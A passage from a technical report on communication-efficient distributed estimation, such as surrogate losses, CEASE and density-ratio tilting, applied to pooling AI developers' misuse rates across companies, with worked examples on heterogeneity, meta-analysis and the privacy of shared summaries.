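When the model has features, the curvature also depends on how common they are in the lead site's logs. Take the model with new and old accounts, fitted with the same two coefficients for all developers. Let s be the share of new accounts in all the logs and s_1 their share at the lead site. If p̄ is the current estimate of the misuse rate among new accounts and r is the pooled rate among them, the surrogate has its minimum at

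p̄ − (s/s_1)(p̄ − r)

Each round therefore multiplies the error by 1 − s/s_1. New accounts produce 10% of the conversations at A and C, 20% at B and 12.3% overall, so the multiplier is −0.23 if A or C leads and 0.39 if B leads. The pooled rate among new accounts is 4.1 in 10,000, and the table shows how quickly each lead site's estimate would approach it, starting from that site's own rate.

| Lead site | Own rate | After one round | After two | After three |
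|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.6 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| B | 8.3 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| C | 4.0 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

C's starting rate rests on two events, so it is close to the pooled rate by luck. But C reduces the error as fast as A does, with a log one two-hundredth the size, because it has the same mix of accounts. The developers should therefore choose a lead site with typical traffic, which need not be the largest company. Gao and colleagues also warn that the method's performance depends on which machine supplies the Hessian. If new accounts made up less than about 6% of the lead site's conversations, which is half their overall share, the error would grow with every round.

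### The guarantee under homogeneity

If every site's data come from the same distribution, the lead site's mix differs from the overall mix only by chance. With 50,000 conversations, C's share of new accounts would typically be within about 1% of its true value, so a round would leave about 1% of the error. These chance differences shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records at a site.

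Jordan and colleagues proved a general version for K sites with n records each. With high probability, each round multiplies the estimate's distance from the pooled fit by at most a constant times 1/√n, provided the starting estimate is within a distance of order 1/√n of the truth. The lead site's own fit normally meets this condition. Matching the pooled fit's accuracy then takes about log K/log n rounds, rounded up, so one round is enough if there are fewer sites than records per site. When sites are small, the developers can run more rounds, but simple averaging can't be improved this way.

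Rare events affect the starting estimate more than the rounds that follow. With ten events, C's estimate of the overall log-odds has a standard error of about 0.3, and some of its 21 coefficients might have no finite estimate. But the multiplier depends on the features of C's 50,000 conversations rather than on its ten events. Uncommon features are still a problem. If only 1 in 1,000 conversations comes through a VPN, C has about 50 of them, and a round would typically leave about 14% of the error for that group.

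Fan, Guo and Wang (2019), in *Communication-Efficient Accurate Statistical Estimation*, gave a more explicit bound on the multiplier. It is at most δ/ρ, where δ is the largest difference between any site's Hessian and the pooled one, and ρ is the weakest curvature of the sites' losses in any direction. For models such as logistic regression, this ratio grows roughly with √(p/n), where p is the number of features and n is the number of records per site. A model with four times as many features therefore needs about four times as many records per site to converge as fast. The starting estimate can also be much worse than Jordan and colleagues assume. It can even be zero for every coefficient if the curvature conditions hold over a wide enough region.

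### Simulations and confidence intervals

Jordan and colleagues simulated logistic regressions with 2, 10 and 50 features. In one set of tests, they divided 524,288 records among machines that held between 100 and 10,000 each. They started from the simple average and ran one, two or three rounds. One round was almost as accurate as the pooled fit when each machine held enough records. When each machine held few records, the second and third rounds didn't improve accuracy further, because the lead machine's Hessian was too inaccurate. All three versions were still more accurate than the simple average or one machine's own fit.

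In another set of experiments, the number of machines rose from 100 to 10,000 while the number of records per machine stayed fixed. The simple average stopped improving as the data grew. With 10 features and 256 records per machine, two rounds were as accurate as the pooled fit, even with 10,000 machines.

These tests had many small sites, and about half the records were events because the simulated features were symmetric around zero and the model had no intercept. AI developers instead have a few very large logs in which events are rare. The large logs should help, but the simulations provide little evidence about features that almost never occur together with misuse.

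The lead site can compute confidence intervals without another exchange. If H̃ is the Hessian of the surrogate loss at its minimum, the standard error of a coefficient is the square root of its diagonal entry in H̃⁻¹/N. In the one-parameter example, this is 1/√(13.05 million × 0.0001004), or 0.028 in log-odds, the same as from counting 1,310 events directly. Neither this calculation nor the simple formula for counts includes the errors of each developer's audit.

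A more robust formula also uses the variability of the gradients, in case the model describes the data imperfectly. The lead site can estimate this variability from its own records or from the differences between the sites' gradients. Jordan and colleagues tested both methods with 10 features, three rounds and 100 trials. In most settings, the 95% intervals from each method contained the true value about 95% of the time. With only 128 records per machine, both methods' intervals contained it too rarely because the estimate itself was biased. The method based on differences between sites also failed when there were few machines, so a handful of AI developers should use the lead site's records.

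The lead site can also use the surrogate for a Bayesian estimate by multiplying exp(−N L̃(θ)) by a prior and sampling from the result. The prior enters only once, so the developers don't have to remove extra copies of it, as they do in Bayesian federated inference.

### Letting every site optimise

With a single lead site, the other developers compute one gradient and then wait. DANE, which Shamir and colleagues published in 2014, gives every site the same work. A coordinator averages the gradients and sends the average back. Each site then builds a surrogate from its own loss, minimises the surrogate and returns the result. The coordinator averages these results.

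Suppose the three developers do this for the rate among new accounts, starting from A's 1.6 in 10,000. A and C each get 4.7 in 10,000, and B gets 3.2. Averaging their log-odds with equal weights gives a rate of 4.12, almost exactly the pooled rate. A and C overestimate because they have too few new accounts, and B underestimates because it has too many, so the errors largely cancel.

Fan and colleagues proved that, for smooth losses and estimates already near the pooled fit, one round with averaging reduces the error about as much as two rounds with a single lead site. But developers communicate twice in each averaging round, once to send gradients and once to send their results, so the reduction per exchange is about the same. For a joint misuse rate, DANE's greater advantage is that the coordinator needs no raw logs of its own, so a ministry or standards body could fill the role.

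Both versions can fail if the sites have too few records for the number of features. Fan and colleagues' method, CEASE, adds a proximal term, which is a penalty on large steps:

L̃(θ) + (α/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

Here ‖θ − θ̄‖² is the sum of the squared changes in the coefficients, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The proximal term is centred on the latest estimate, so it slows the search without changing where it ends. An ordinary penalty on large coefficients would pull the final estimate away from the pooled fit. CEASE can run with one lead site or with averaging. Fan and colleagues proved that both forms converge if α is at least 4δ²/ρ and the starting estimate is within the region where their assumptions hold. They recommend setting α to about δ²/ρ, since a much larger value makes each round less effective.

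The tests used 10,000 simulated records with 100 features, divided among 5, 10 or 40 machines. Only the two penalised versions converged quickly in every setting, including from a starting estimate of zero. Without a penalty, and with 1,000 records on each of 10 machines, the version with averaging converged but the version with a single lead site did not.

They also trained a spam filter on 3,600 emails with 57 features. Without a penalty, the single-lead version converged with 720 emails on each machine but failed with 360 or 180. It failed even though they started from the simple average and had split one dataset among the machines. A developer with millions of conversations has far more data per feature, but a small developer with many rare features could have the same problem.

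The penalty has to be scaled to the misuse rate. In these tests, Fan and colleagues set α to 0.15 times the number of features divided by n. With 21 coefficients and 50,000 conversations, C's α would be 0.000063. The curvature of the loss at a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000 is only 0.0001, so the penalty would leave about 39% of the error in the one-parameter model after each round, while a single round without it would leave none. The recommended value, δ²/ρ, shrinks in proportion to the misuse rate because δ and ρ both do, so the developers should estimate it from their data instead of copying a value from tests with common events.

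Recent work on sites that may send false gradients uses the same kind of update. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) combines a trusted site's loss with a proximal term, and *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates* (2026) discards the largest and smallest reported values before averaging.

### Tests on hospital records

*ODAL* (Duan, Boland and colleagues, 2019) applied a surrogate loss to logistic regression on patient records. It started from the lead site's own fit, so the sites exchanged data only once. The researchers randomly divided pregnancy records from the University of Pennsylvania's health system among ten artificial clinics, with about 3,557 pregnancies each. For each of 100 medications, they estimated the association with fetal loss, adjusting for age, race, weight and body mass index. On average, the odds ratios differed by 0.46% from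 those estimated on the pooled records.

They also varied the lead site's size in simulations with 10,000 patients and four risk factors. With only 100 patients at the lead site, the surrogate estimate's mean squared error was 1.22 times that of the pooled fit, and the ratio fell to 1.00 as the lead site grew to 9,100 patients. When they divided the patients evenly among 100 sites, the lead site's own fit had 13 times the error of the surrogate estimate.

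A later study, Duan, Boland and colleagues' *Learning from electronic health records across multiple sites* (2020), reports less favorable results for the same application. Estimates that used only gradients were within 10% of the pooled ones for 85 of the 100 medications. An average difference can hide the larger errors for the other 15, especially if errors in opposite directions cancel. But relative errors can look large for a medication with almost no effect, because the pooled coefficient is close to zero.

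The 2020 study also tested a second version, ODAL2, in which each site also sends its Hessian, so the lead site has to supply only the third and higher derivatives. ODAL2's estimates for 99 of the 100 medications were within 10% of the pooled estimates. In the simulations, the relative bias fell from under 3% to under 0.1%. *Advancing Interpretable Regression Analysis for Binary Data*, which estimates relative risks instead of odds ratios, also has its sites send Hessians.

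OHDSI (2020), a research network for health data, compared surrogate estimates with averaged local fits. The researchers fitted a two-part model to records from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. A logistic part described whether a patient had any events, and another part described how many. AI developers could use such a model to study whether an account misuses a system and how often. In the logistic part, the surrogate estimates differed from the pooled ones by 0.08% to 5.02%, while the averaged estimates differed by 4.15% to 63.6%. In the other part, the surrogate estimates differed by less than 0.5% and the averaged ones by 5.89% to 11.7%.

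These results favour surrogate losses over simple averaging when local fits are poor. But random assignment in the 2019 study made the ten clinics alike, which removed any real differences between hospitals before the researchers ran the method. Three AI companies with different products and customers would be a harder test.

### Whether saving communication matters

Jordan and colleagues designed their method for systems in which sending data between machines is slow. This would not be a problem for a few AI companies fitting a model with 20 features. Even with the full Hessian, each developer would send only 252 numbers per round, about two kilobytes.

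The developers could therefore run Newton's method on the pooled loss by repeating Huang and Huo's one-step update until the pooled gradient is almost zero. This gives the exact pooled fit however different the developers' data are, provided that fit exists and the method converges. GLORE, an early system for hospital networks, works this way. *Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space* describes it as one of the first distributed logistic regressions to match a pooled analysis exactly.

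In Duan and colleagues' 2019 simulations, standard software took 6 to 10 such rounds to reach the pooled fit. A good starting estimate cuts this number considerably, because each round roughly squares the error near the solution. In the one-parameter model, an error of 0.1 in log-odds falls to 0.005 after one round and 0.00001 after two. If the developers start from the average of their local fits, two rounds will often be enough.

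For a model with 20 features, the main options compare as follows.

| Method | Numbers each developer sends per round | Exchanges per round | Lead site with raw data | Distance from the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate loss | 21 | 1 | Yes | Shrinks each round if the data are alike |
| DANE, or CEASE with averaging | 42 | 2 | No | Shrinks each round if the data are alike |
| ODAL2 | 252 | 1 | Yes | Usually small after one round |
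| Newton's method | 252 | 1 | No | None, after enough rounds |

Sending a large table once can take less data than sending short lists many times. Alsulaimawi compared the one-shot method for linear models with FedAvg, in which sites repeatedly train a model locally and average the results. With 100 features and 20 sites, the one-shot method sent 0.82 megabytes and matched a fit on the pooled data. After 200 rounds, FedAvg had sent 3.20 megabytes and was still slightly less accurate.

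Gradients have an advantage over Hessians when a model has very many features, such as one for each word or phrase in a prompt. With a million features, a gradient takes about 8 megabytes and a Hessian about 4 terabytes. *Multisite learning of high-dimensional heterogeneous data*, which studied opioid use disorder at five clinical sites, describes the burden of sending Hessians as a problem for genetic studies with millions of variants. Jordan and colleagues' surrogate can also include a lasso penalty, which sets the coefficients of most features to zero. In their test with linear models, one round matched a lasso fitted to all the data even when the lead machine had 720 records and many more features than records.

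For a small model, fewer rounds mainly save people's time. Every exchange may need approval from each company's privacy and competition lawyers, so if approval takes a week, eight rounds take two months. The companies could avoid repeated approvals by approving the software once, with fixed limits on what it may send. Each company would still have to keep its system available, and Montagnani and colleagues point out that the slowest participant determines the pace of an iterative analysis.

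They add that when a new centre joins, all the others must take part in further rounds. A single surrogate round avoids this. If a fourth developer joins later, it can compute its gradient at the same θ̄ and send it to the lead site, which updates the weighted average and minimises the surrogate again. The first three developers don't need to recompute their gradients.

Monthly reporting would also multiply the number of exchanges. *Renewable Lasso without Batch-Number Constraints* (2026) extends the surrogate loss to data that arrive in batches, with sites again sending gradients to a lead machine. Developers could start from last month's coefficients, and one round a month might be enough if misuse patterns had changed little.

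Fewer exchanges also disclose less. If the surrogate method starts from an average of local fits, each developer sends 21 coefficients, their 21 variances and 21 gradient entries in one round, 63 numbers in all. With eight rounds of Newton's method, it would send 2,016. Each gradient at a new estimate gives the recipient more equations that the developer's records must satisfy, and some of these may reveal something about individual users. The lead site may also be a competitor, which could learn about the other developers' misuse from their separate gradients. It needs only the weighted sum, so secure aggregation could hide each developer's report.

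## When the developers' data differ

Most guarantees for averaged fits and surrogate losses assume homogeneity, meaning that all the developers' records come from the same distribution. This assumption is almost certainly false for AI developers, because they have different customers, products and safeguards. As a result, they may fail to reach the pooled estimate because the lead site's loss function has a different curvature from the others'. Even if they reach it exactly, it may not describe any of them accurately.

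Developers can reach the pooled estimate by running more rounds, choosing a different lead site or using a different algorithm. These changes don't help when the pooled estimate is misleading, because an analyst with all the raw logs would get the same number. The table sorts the main differences between developers by the problem they cause. It leaves out differences between detectors, which each developer has to correct for before sending any figures.

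| Difference | Can the joint fit miss the pooled estimate? | Can the pooled estimate mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| User mix | Yes, if a group that is common elsewhere is rare at the lead site | Yes, because the overall rate moves with the mix |
| Product | Yes, and a lead site without an API has no curvature at all for API use | Yes, if one product attracts much more misuse |
| Language | Yes, if the lead site has few conversations in a language | Yes, if safeguards work less well in some languages |
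| Safeguards | No, if all developers share the same coefficients | Yes, because the same users succeed more often at one developer |
| Period | Only if the mix of use changed between the periods | Yes, if a new model or a new attack appeared in between |

### A lead site with the wrong mix of users

Take the earlier logistic regression with new and old accounts, and suppose that everyone already knows the intercept. If s is the share of conversations from new accounts in all the logs and s_1 their share at the lead site, each surrogate round still multiplies the error in the estimated rate among new accounts by

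1 − s/s_1

Suppose new accounts produce 15% of all conversations but only 5% of the lead site's. The multiplier is 1 − 15/5 = −2, so each step is three times too long and the estimate lands on the other side of the pooled rate, twice as far away. If the pooled rate among new accounts is 4 in 10,000 and the lead site starts from 5, its estimate is 2 after one round and 8 after two. The third round would require an impossible rate of −4, so the surrogate loss has no minimum and the software fails.

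If new accounts produce 30% of the lead site's conversations instead, the multiplier is 1 − 15/30 = 0.5. The estimates are then 4.5, 4.25 and 4.13, which converge slowly. In this model, the estimates always converge when the lead site has too many new accounts. However, the developers can't choose a lead site where every kind of conversation is over-represented. If it has an unusually large share of English conversations, for example, some other language must be under-represented.

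A larger log doesn't help when the developers' user mixes really differ. The multiplier is −2 whether the lead site has 50,000 conversations or 10 million.

The lead site can at least notice the problem, because the pooled gradient doubles along with the error. But developers that stop after one round would have to compute their gradients once more for the lead site to notice it.

### What a proximal term changes

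Fan and colleagues proved that the basic surrogate method converges if δ, the gap between Hessians, is smaller than the weakest curvature at any site. They call δ the homogeneity parameter. The proof doesn't require random samples, so it also covers developers whose user populations differ.

Suppose three developers of equal size have 5%, 10% and 30% of their conversations from new accounts, which makes 15% overall. The factor p(1 − p) in the curvature is the same for all three, so we can use the shares alone for the comparison. The largest gap is 15 and the weakest curvature is 5, so the theorem gives no guarantee, yet two of the three developers could lead successfully. The theorem is conservative because it combines the largest gap with the weakest curvature, even though they belong to different developers.

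A proximal term, the penalty on large steps that Fan and colleagues add in CEASE, changes the multiplier near the solution to

1 − s/(s_1 + α)

Here α is on the same scale as the percentages. The recommended α is δ²/ρ, where ρ is the pooled curvature, which gives 15²/15 = 15. The proof guarantees convergence when α is at least four times that value, or 60.

| Lead site's share of new accounts | No proximal term | α = 15 | α = 60 |
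|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 10% | −0.5 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| 30% | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| All three, averaged | −0.67 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

With the recommended setting, even the 5% developer can lead, and its error falls below 1% in four rounds. With α = 60, this would take 18 rounds. The same term slows the 30% developer, which would have converged without it. The developers would still have to scale α to the misuse rate.

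Averaging the results of all three lead sites converges here without a proximal term, but more slowly than using either the 10% or the 30% developer as the only lead site. Fan and colleagues found that averaging roughly doubles the speed, but their result applies only when the sites are similar.

The developers can avoid most of this trouble by sending their shares of new accounts before they choose a lead site. If the model has 20 features, they can instead send their Hessians and run Newton's method, which needs no lead site. A few companies with a small model can therefore reach the pooled estimate.

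### A pooled rate that describes nobody

In the earlier invented example, the pooled rate is 1.0 in 10,000, while the rates are 0.4 for developer A, 3.0 for B and 2.0 for C. The 95% intervals are 0.36 to 0.44 for A and 2.8 to 3.2 for B. Even if each audit adds an error of 14%, these intervals widen only to about 0.3 to 0.5 and 2.2 to 3.8. A and B clearly have different rates, and the pooled rate is more than double A's rate and only a third of B's.

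C's interval runs from 1.0 to 3.7, so the pooled rate is only just compatible with its data. C had ten events in 50,000 conversations, where A's rate would produce two and B's would produce 15, so C probably resembles B more than A.

The coefficients of a joint model can be even more misleading. In the example, the odds of misuse for new accounts are between 2.25 and 6 times those for other accounts, depending on the developer. If the developers fit one model with the same intercept for all three, the pooled odds ratio is 7.3, higher than at any of them. B has both more misuse and a larger share of new accounts, so the model attributes part of B's higher rate to accounts being new. Giving each developer a separate intercept lowers the odds ratio to 5.3.

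Effects can also cancel out. *Learning Centre Partitions from Summaries* (Debaly, Ethier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two sites where a feature has equal and opposite effects. The average effect is zero, so an analyst might conclude that the feature doesn't matter when it matters at both sites. For example, a developer that checks new accounts strictly might have less misuse among new accounts than among old ones, while its competitor has more.

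### When traffic shifts between developers

A pooled rate can also change when no developer's rate does. Suppose A's traffic and events both double, to 800 events in 20 million conversations, while B and C stay the same. The pooled rate falls by 26%, to 0.74 in 10,000 (1,710 events in 23.05 million conversations), only because A's share of the conversations grows from 77% to 87%. If B's traffic and events had doubled instead, the pooled rate would have risen by 37%.

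A shift like this can hide a rise in one developer's misuse rate. If B's rate rose by a quarter while A doubled in size, the pooled rate would still fall by 16%. A ministry that watched only the pooled rate might conclude that its policy had worked, even though no developer had improved and B had got worse.

The developers can separate the two effects with the counts they already send. Let w_j be developer j's share of all conversations and p_j its misuse rate. The change in the pooled rate between an old and a new period is

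Σ w_j(old) × [p_j(new) − p_j(old)] + Σ [w_j(new) − w_j(old)] × p_j(new)

The first sum shows how much the pooled rate would have changed if traffic shares had stayed constant, and the second shows the effect of the shift in traffic. When only A's traffic doubles, the first sum is zero and the second is −0.26 in 10,000. The same calculation works within a single developer, with products or languages in place of companies. To show trends, the coordinating body should therefore publish a rate calculated with fixed traffic shares next to the actual pooled rate.

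### Letting each developer keep its own parameters

A joint model can let some parameters differ between developers. Duan, Ning and Chen (2019), in *Heterogeneity-Aware and Communication-Efficient Distributed Statistical Inference*, divide the parameters into β, which all sites share, and γ_j, which is specific to site j. In the example, β would be the effect of a new account and γ_j would be developer j's intercept.

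The difficulty is that an ordinary surrogate loss uses the lead site's curvature for everyone, and the lead site's records reflect its own γ. Duan and colleagues correct for this with density-ratio tilting. To imitate site j, the lead site gives each of its records the weight

f(y; β, γ_j) / f(y; β, γ_1)

where f is the probability of the record's outcome under the model. Among old accounts, misuse is 6.25 times as common at B as at A. If A leads, it therefore gives each misuse record from an old account a weight of about 6.25 when it imitates B, and each harmless one a weight just under 1. A's 240 events then count as 1,500 in 9 million, which is B's rate.

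The procedure resembles the ordinary surrogate method:

1. Each site fits the model to its own records and sends its estimates of β and γ_j.
2. The sites use the average β as a common starting point, and each computes a gradient for β there.
3. The lead site builds a tilted approximation for every site, corrects its slope with the gradients and solves for β.

An error in a site's γ_j would otherwise affect β, so each site subtracts the part of its gradient for β that its gradient for γ_j can predict. The result is the efficient score, which small errors in γ_j barely change. Sites exchange an amount of data of the same order as in the method of Jordan and colleagues.

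Duan and colleagues tested this on simulated logistic regressions with 100 records at each of 10 or 50 sites. The intercept and the effect of one background variable differed between sites, while the effect of interest was the same everywhere. The ordinary surrogate method, which ignored these differences, was substantially biased whether the outcome was common or rare. Averaging local fits worked well only when both the outcome and the feature of interest were common, and adding sites didn't reduce its bias. One round of the new method reduced this bias in every setting, but it took a second round to get a stable estimate when both the outcome and the feature were rare.

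The "rare" events in these tests occurred in 6% or 7% of records, which is hundreds of times the misuse rate in the example. However, a site with 100 records would have had only six or seven events, so the tests are still somewhat relevant to a developer as small as C. In tests where the sites differed very little, all the methods performed about equally well, so ignoring minor differences between developers should do little harm.

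Every simulated site had the same distribution of features, so these tests don't show what happens when the user mix differs. In a logistic regression, the weights average to 1 within each group of accounts, so a lead site with 5% new accounts would still have 5% after tilting. The method would mainly correct for differences in the intercepts. To correct the mix as well, the lead site could multiply the weights of new-account records by 3 and those of old-account records by 0.89, which would raise the share of new accounts to 15%. With 20 features, it would need a model of how the combination of features differs between developers, and errors in that model would affect the result.

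Duan and colleagues also analysed records from five clinical sites in Florida to study whether depression and anxiety were associated with opioid use disorder among 4,287 patients prescribed opioids. Anxiety was significantly associated with the disorder under every method, although the averaged estimate differed from the new one by 18.4%. For depression, the averaged estimate was negative and the new one positive, but neither was statistically significant. The researchers trust the positive estimate more because earlier studies had found that depression increases the risk.

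This comparison somewhat overstates the new method's advantage, because the average it was compared with gave all five sites equal weight. The sites' own estimates for depression range from −1.19 to 0.67, and the lowest is one of the least precise. Using inverse-variance weights alone would have changed the average from −0.16 to 0.17.

Developers may also record different features. For example, only some might record whether an account uses a VPN. *A Communication-Efficient Distributed Algorithm for Learning* (2025) extends tilting to this situation. Each site fits a reduced model with the features it has, and the lead site combines the results into an estimate of the full model.

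### Estimating the spread between developers

Random-effects meta-analysis treats the developers' true misuse rates as draws from a wider distribution. *A selective review on calibration information from similar studies* (Qin, Liu and Li, 2021) describes the standard version. Developer j's estimated log misuse rate, θ̂_j, varies around its true value, θ_j, with a known variance. The true values vary around a common mean θ with variance τ². The analysis estimates θ and τ, which measures the spread between developers.

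Let w_j now be one divided by the variance of θ̂_j, and θ̂ the average of the estimates with these weights. Cochran's Q measures how far apart the estimates are:

Q = Σ w_j (θ̂_j − θ̂)²

If all developers have the same true rate, Q is about K − 1 on average. Any spread makes it larger, and the usual estimate of the spread comes from the excess:

τ² = (Q − (K − 1)) / (Σw_j − Σw_j²/Σw_j)

For the three developers, with audit errors of 14% included, Q is about 97 and τ is about 1.3. Each developer's weight is 1/(τ² + v), where v is its own variance. Because τ² is much larger than v for all three, the weights are almost equal. The estimated rate for a typical developer is 1.3 in 10,000, with an interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

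This method estimates a typical developer's misuse rate, while the pooled rate is the share of all conversations that are misuse. The estimate hardly changes when A doubles its traffic, but C's ten events count almost as much as B's 900. A ministry that wants to know how much misuse occurs should not use this estimate.

The larger problem is the small number of developers. Even if each one knew its own rate exactly, three rates would provide little information about the distribution they came from. If the log rates are normally distributed, the chi-square distribution can be used to calculate how far the true spread could be from the estimate.

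| Number of developers | 95% interval for the true spread, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 4 | 0.6 to 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.6 to 2.5 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

If the spread estimated from three developers is 1.3, the true spread could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 8. At 0.7, a typical developer's rate differs from the middle one by a factor of two, and at 8 by a factor of about 3,000. The interval of 0.3 to 5.8 is too narrow because it doesn't account for this uncertainty.

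The estimate can also miss real differences between developers. Qin and colleagues note that the formula can give a negative τ² in small samples, which analysts replace with zero. If the true spread is as large as each developer's standard error, the formula gives a negative value about 39% of the time with three developers and 22% with six. Collecting more months of data makes each developer's rate more precise but doesn't add developers. When there are only a few developers, it is therefore better to list their rates than to estimate a distribution from them.

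### Testing whether developers differ

Cochran's Q also tests whether the developers' true rates differ. If three developers have the same true rate, Q exceeds 6.0 only 5% of the time, so the value of 97 for A, B and C shows that their true rates are not all the same. For B and C alone, Q is 1.2, well below the threshold of 3.8 for two developers.

The test can also check whether a coefficient is the same at every site. For the Florida sites' own estimates, the test statistic is 11.6 for depression and 7.6 for anxiety, against a threshold of 9.5 for five sites. A common effect is plausible for anxiety but doubtful for depression. Duan and colleagues assumed a common effect for both, so their single estimate for depression may average over real differences between the sites.

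With many coefficients, testing each one separately ignores how their errors are correlated. Debaly and colleagues developed a version that tests all the coefficients together, and used it to sort sites into groups. Each site sends the coordinating centre its coefficients, the curvature of its loss and the variance of its gradient. The centre first tests whether all sites are alike. If they aren't, it starts a group with one site, then tests each remaining site in turn against every existing group. It adds the site to the best match, or starts a new group if none fits. In the example, A would form one group, and B and C would form another with a combined rate of 3.0 in 10,000.

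A test at the 5% level will separate some sites that belong together, however large their logs are. To reduce this error, the sites resample their data and send new coefficients, and the centre checks again whether any groups should merge. Each repetition also raises the chance of wrongly grouping sites that differ.

In simulations, the result depended heavily on the threshold for merging. Debaly and colleagues simulated 20 sites in four groups and 40 sites in six, with 500 to 5,000 records at each site. With the strictest of three thresholds, the method separated roughly 75% to 88% of the pairs of sites that belonged together. With the most lenient, in a difficult case with 20 sites and 500 records at each, it grouped together about a third of the pairs that belonged apart. The middle threshold worked best overall. When the groups were far apart and each site had 5,000 records, the method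 recovered the groups almost perfectly.

With very large logs, the method is more likely to put every developer in its own group. The researchers applied it to flight delays at 22 American airports, with 100,000 flights from each, and it separated every airport at all the settings they tried. The airports' delay rates did differ, from about 19% to 38%, but with that much data even small differences become statistically significant. Two developers with 40,000 events each would fail a simple test of equal rates if their rates differed by only 2%, before counting audit errors.

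Small logs have the opposite problem. C's log has too little data to show a difference from B's, so the two pass the test and C joins B's group, even though C's true rate could be anywhere from a third of B's to 1.4 times B's.

The method also assumes that the sites' errors are independent. Debaly and colleagues warn that this is doubtful for airports, where one storm can delay flights across the network. The assumption is also doubtful for AI developers, since one criminal group may attack several services in the same week.

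### Looking for shared types of user

Developers may differ mainly because they attract the same types of user in different proportions. If they record the type, for example whether an account is new, they can standardise their rates. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed inference for heterogeneous mixture models using multi-site data*, designed a method for types that nobody has recorded. With two types, the data at site j have the distribution

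λ_j f(y; μ_1) + (1 − λ_j) f(y; μ_0)

where μ_1 and μ_0 describe the types and are the same everywhere, and λ_j is the share of the first type at site j.

In an invented example, one type of account misuses a model in 20 of every 10,000 conversations and the other in 0.2. If the first type produces 1% of developer A's conversations and 14% of developer B's, the developers' overall rates are 0.4 and 3.0 per 10,000. A ministry would then learn that the developers have different mixes of customers, though each type of account misuses the model at the same rate at both.

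The sites could each look for types in their own data and average the results, but one site's "type 1" may be another's "type 2", or may match neither. Liu and colleagues avoid this matching problem by fitting the types jointly:

1. Each site calculates how likely each of its records is to belong to each type, given the current description of the types.
2. It averages these probabilities to update its own λ_j, and sends λ_j and a gradient to the lead site.
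3. The lead site tilts its records to resemble every other site's, updates the description of the types and sends it back.

The sites repeat these steps until the estimates settle. In simulations with 10 or 30 sites and 1,000 or 3,000 records at each, the method had almost the same bias and variance as a fit to the pooled data. Averaging matched local types gave larger errors, and adding sites didn't remove its bias. In the paper's examples, the estimates were within 0.01% of the pooled ones after 50 iterations, each of which requires an exchange.

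The only evidence comes from simulations, which were easier than finding misusers because each type made up between 20% and 80% of every site's records. Serious misusers may be far below 1% of accounts. The method also assumes that the number of types is known and the same at every site. A single yes-or-no label per conversation can't reveal hidden types, because many combinations of types and shares produce the same overall rate, so developers would need several measurements for each account. For now, the method is better suited to research into why developers differ than to regular reporting.

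### One rate, a range or separate rates

To decide which figures to publish, the developers should agree in advance on how large a difference between their rates would matter, such as a factor of two. They can then compare this limit with the 95% interval for the ratio between any two developers' rates, which should account for audit errors. They should do this separately for each product, using the same period for every developer. A significance test isn't enough on its own, because its result depends so much on the size of the logs.

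- If every ratio's interval lies between one half and two, they publish one rate.
- If some intervals extend beyond these limits but none lies entirely outside them, they publish the pooled rate with a range from the lowest developer's rate to the highest.
- If any interval lies entirely outside the limits, they publish separate rates, or one for each group of similar developers.

The earlier split of A's and B's counts by product includes all three cases. The table assumes an audit error of 14% for each developer and product.

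| | A's rate per 10,000 | B's rate per 10,000 | B's rate divided by A's (95% interval) | What to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 4.2 | 4.35 | 0.7 to 1.6 | One rate, 4.3 |
| Consumer chat | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 to 2.6 | The pooled rate, 0.21, with a range of 0.2 to 0.3 |
| All use | 0.4 | 3.0 | 5.0 to 11.2 | Separate rates |

C has too few events to split by product, so the coordinating body should list C's overall rate separately, with its wide interval. The body can still publish the pooled rate for all use alongside the separate rates, as a measure of how common misuse is across the market. A ministry concerned about help with biological weapons might choose a limit below two. A smaller limit requires more precise audits, because with audit errors of 14%, the interval for the ratio of two developers' rates would run from about 0.7 to 1.5 even if the rates were identical.

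## What the summaries reveal, and how to protect them

A developer that doesn't share its raw logs can still expose its users through the summaries it sends. A small count may concern one person, and a gradient may be based on only a few conversations. The number of conversations also shows rivals how much business a developer does. Secure aggregation reduces these risks by revealing only the total across developers. Differential privacy adds noise so the published figures reveal little about any one person.

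### Recovery by subtraction

Suppose developer C from the earlier example reports 10 events in 50,000 conversations (the numbers are invented). A subscriber then closes an account and asks C to delete the account's logs, so C sends a corrected report.

| Report | Events | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 50,000 |
| Corrected | 9 | 49,960 |
| Difference | 1 | 40 |

Anyone who has both reports and knows who left can tell that one of that person's 40 conversations broke the rule, though neither report reveals this on its own.

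Small table cells cause the same problem within a single report. If C had only three conversations in Icelandic and one was misuse, a reader who knows an Icelandic customer of C could make a good guess about who was responsible. Leaving out a small cell doesn't always hide it. If C publishes its total of 10 events and the 8 from consumer chat, readers can work out that the missing API figure is 2. To prevent this, C would have to withhold a second cell.

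Denominators mainly expose the company, because monthly conversation counts by product and language would show C's rivals where C is gaining customers. Event counts can also embarrass a developer. CDT notes that companies may hesitate to share data showing that people use their products for unsavoury purposes.

### What tables and gradients reveal

Longer summaries can reveal whole records. *Differentially Private One-Shot Federated Inference for Linear Mixed Models* (Hanada, Shimokawa and Maruo, 2026) gives an example with three patients. The site records whether each patient tested positive, was male and used drive-through testing. It shares only the sums of products between these features, the same kind of table that sites send in the one-shot method for linear models. The table shows one positive test, one man, no drive-through tests and no patient who was both positive and male, so the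 recipient can reconstruct all three records.

A gradient can be just as revealing when events are rare. For logistic regression, the gradient of a developer's total loss is

Σ p_i x_i − Σ y_i x_i

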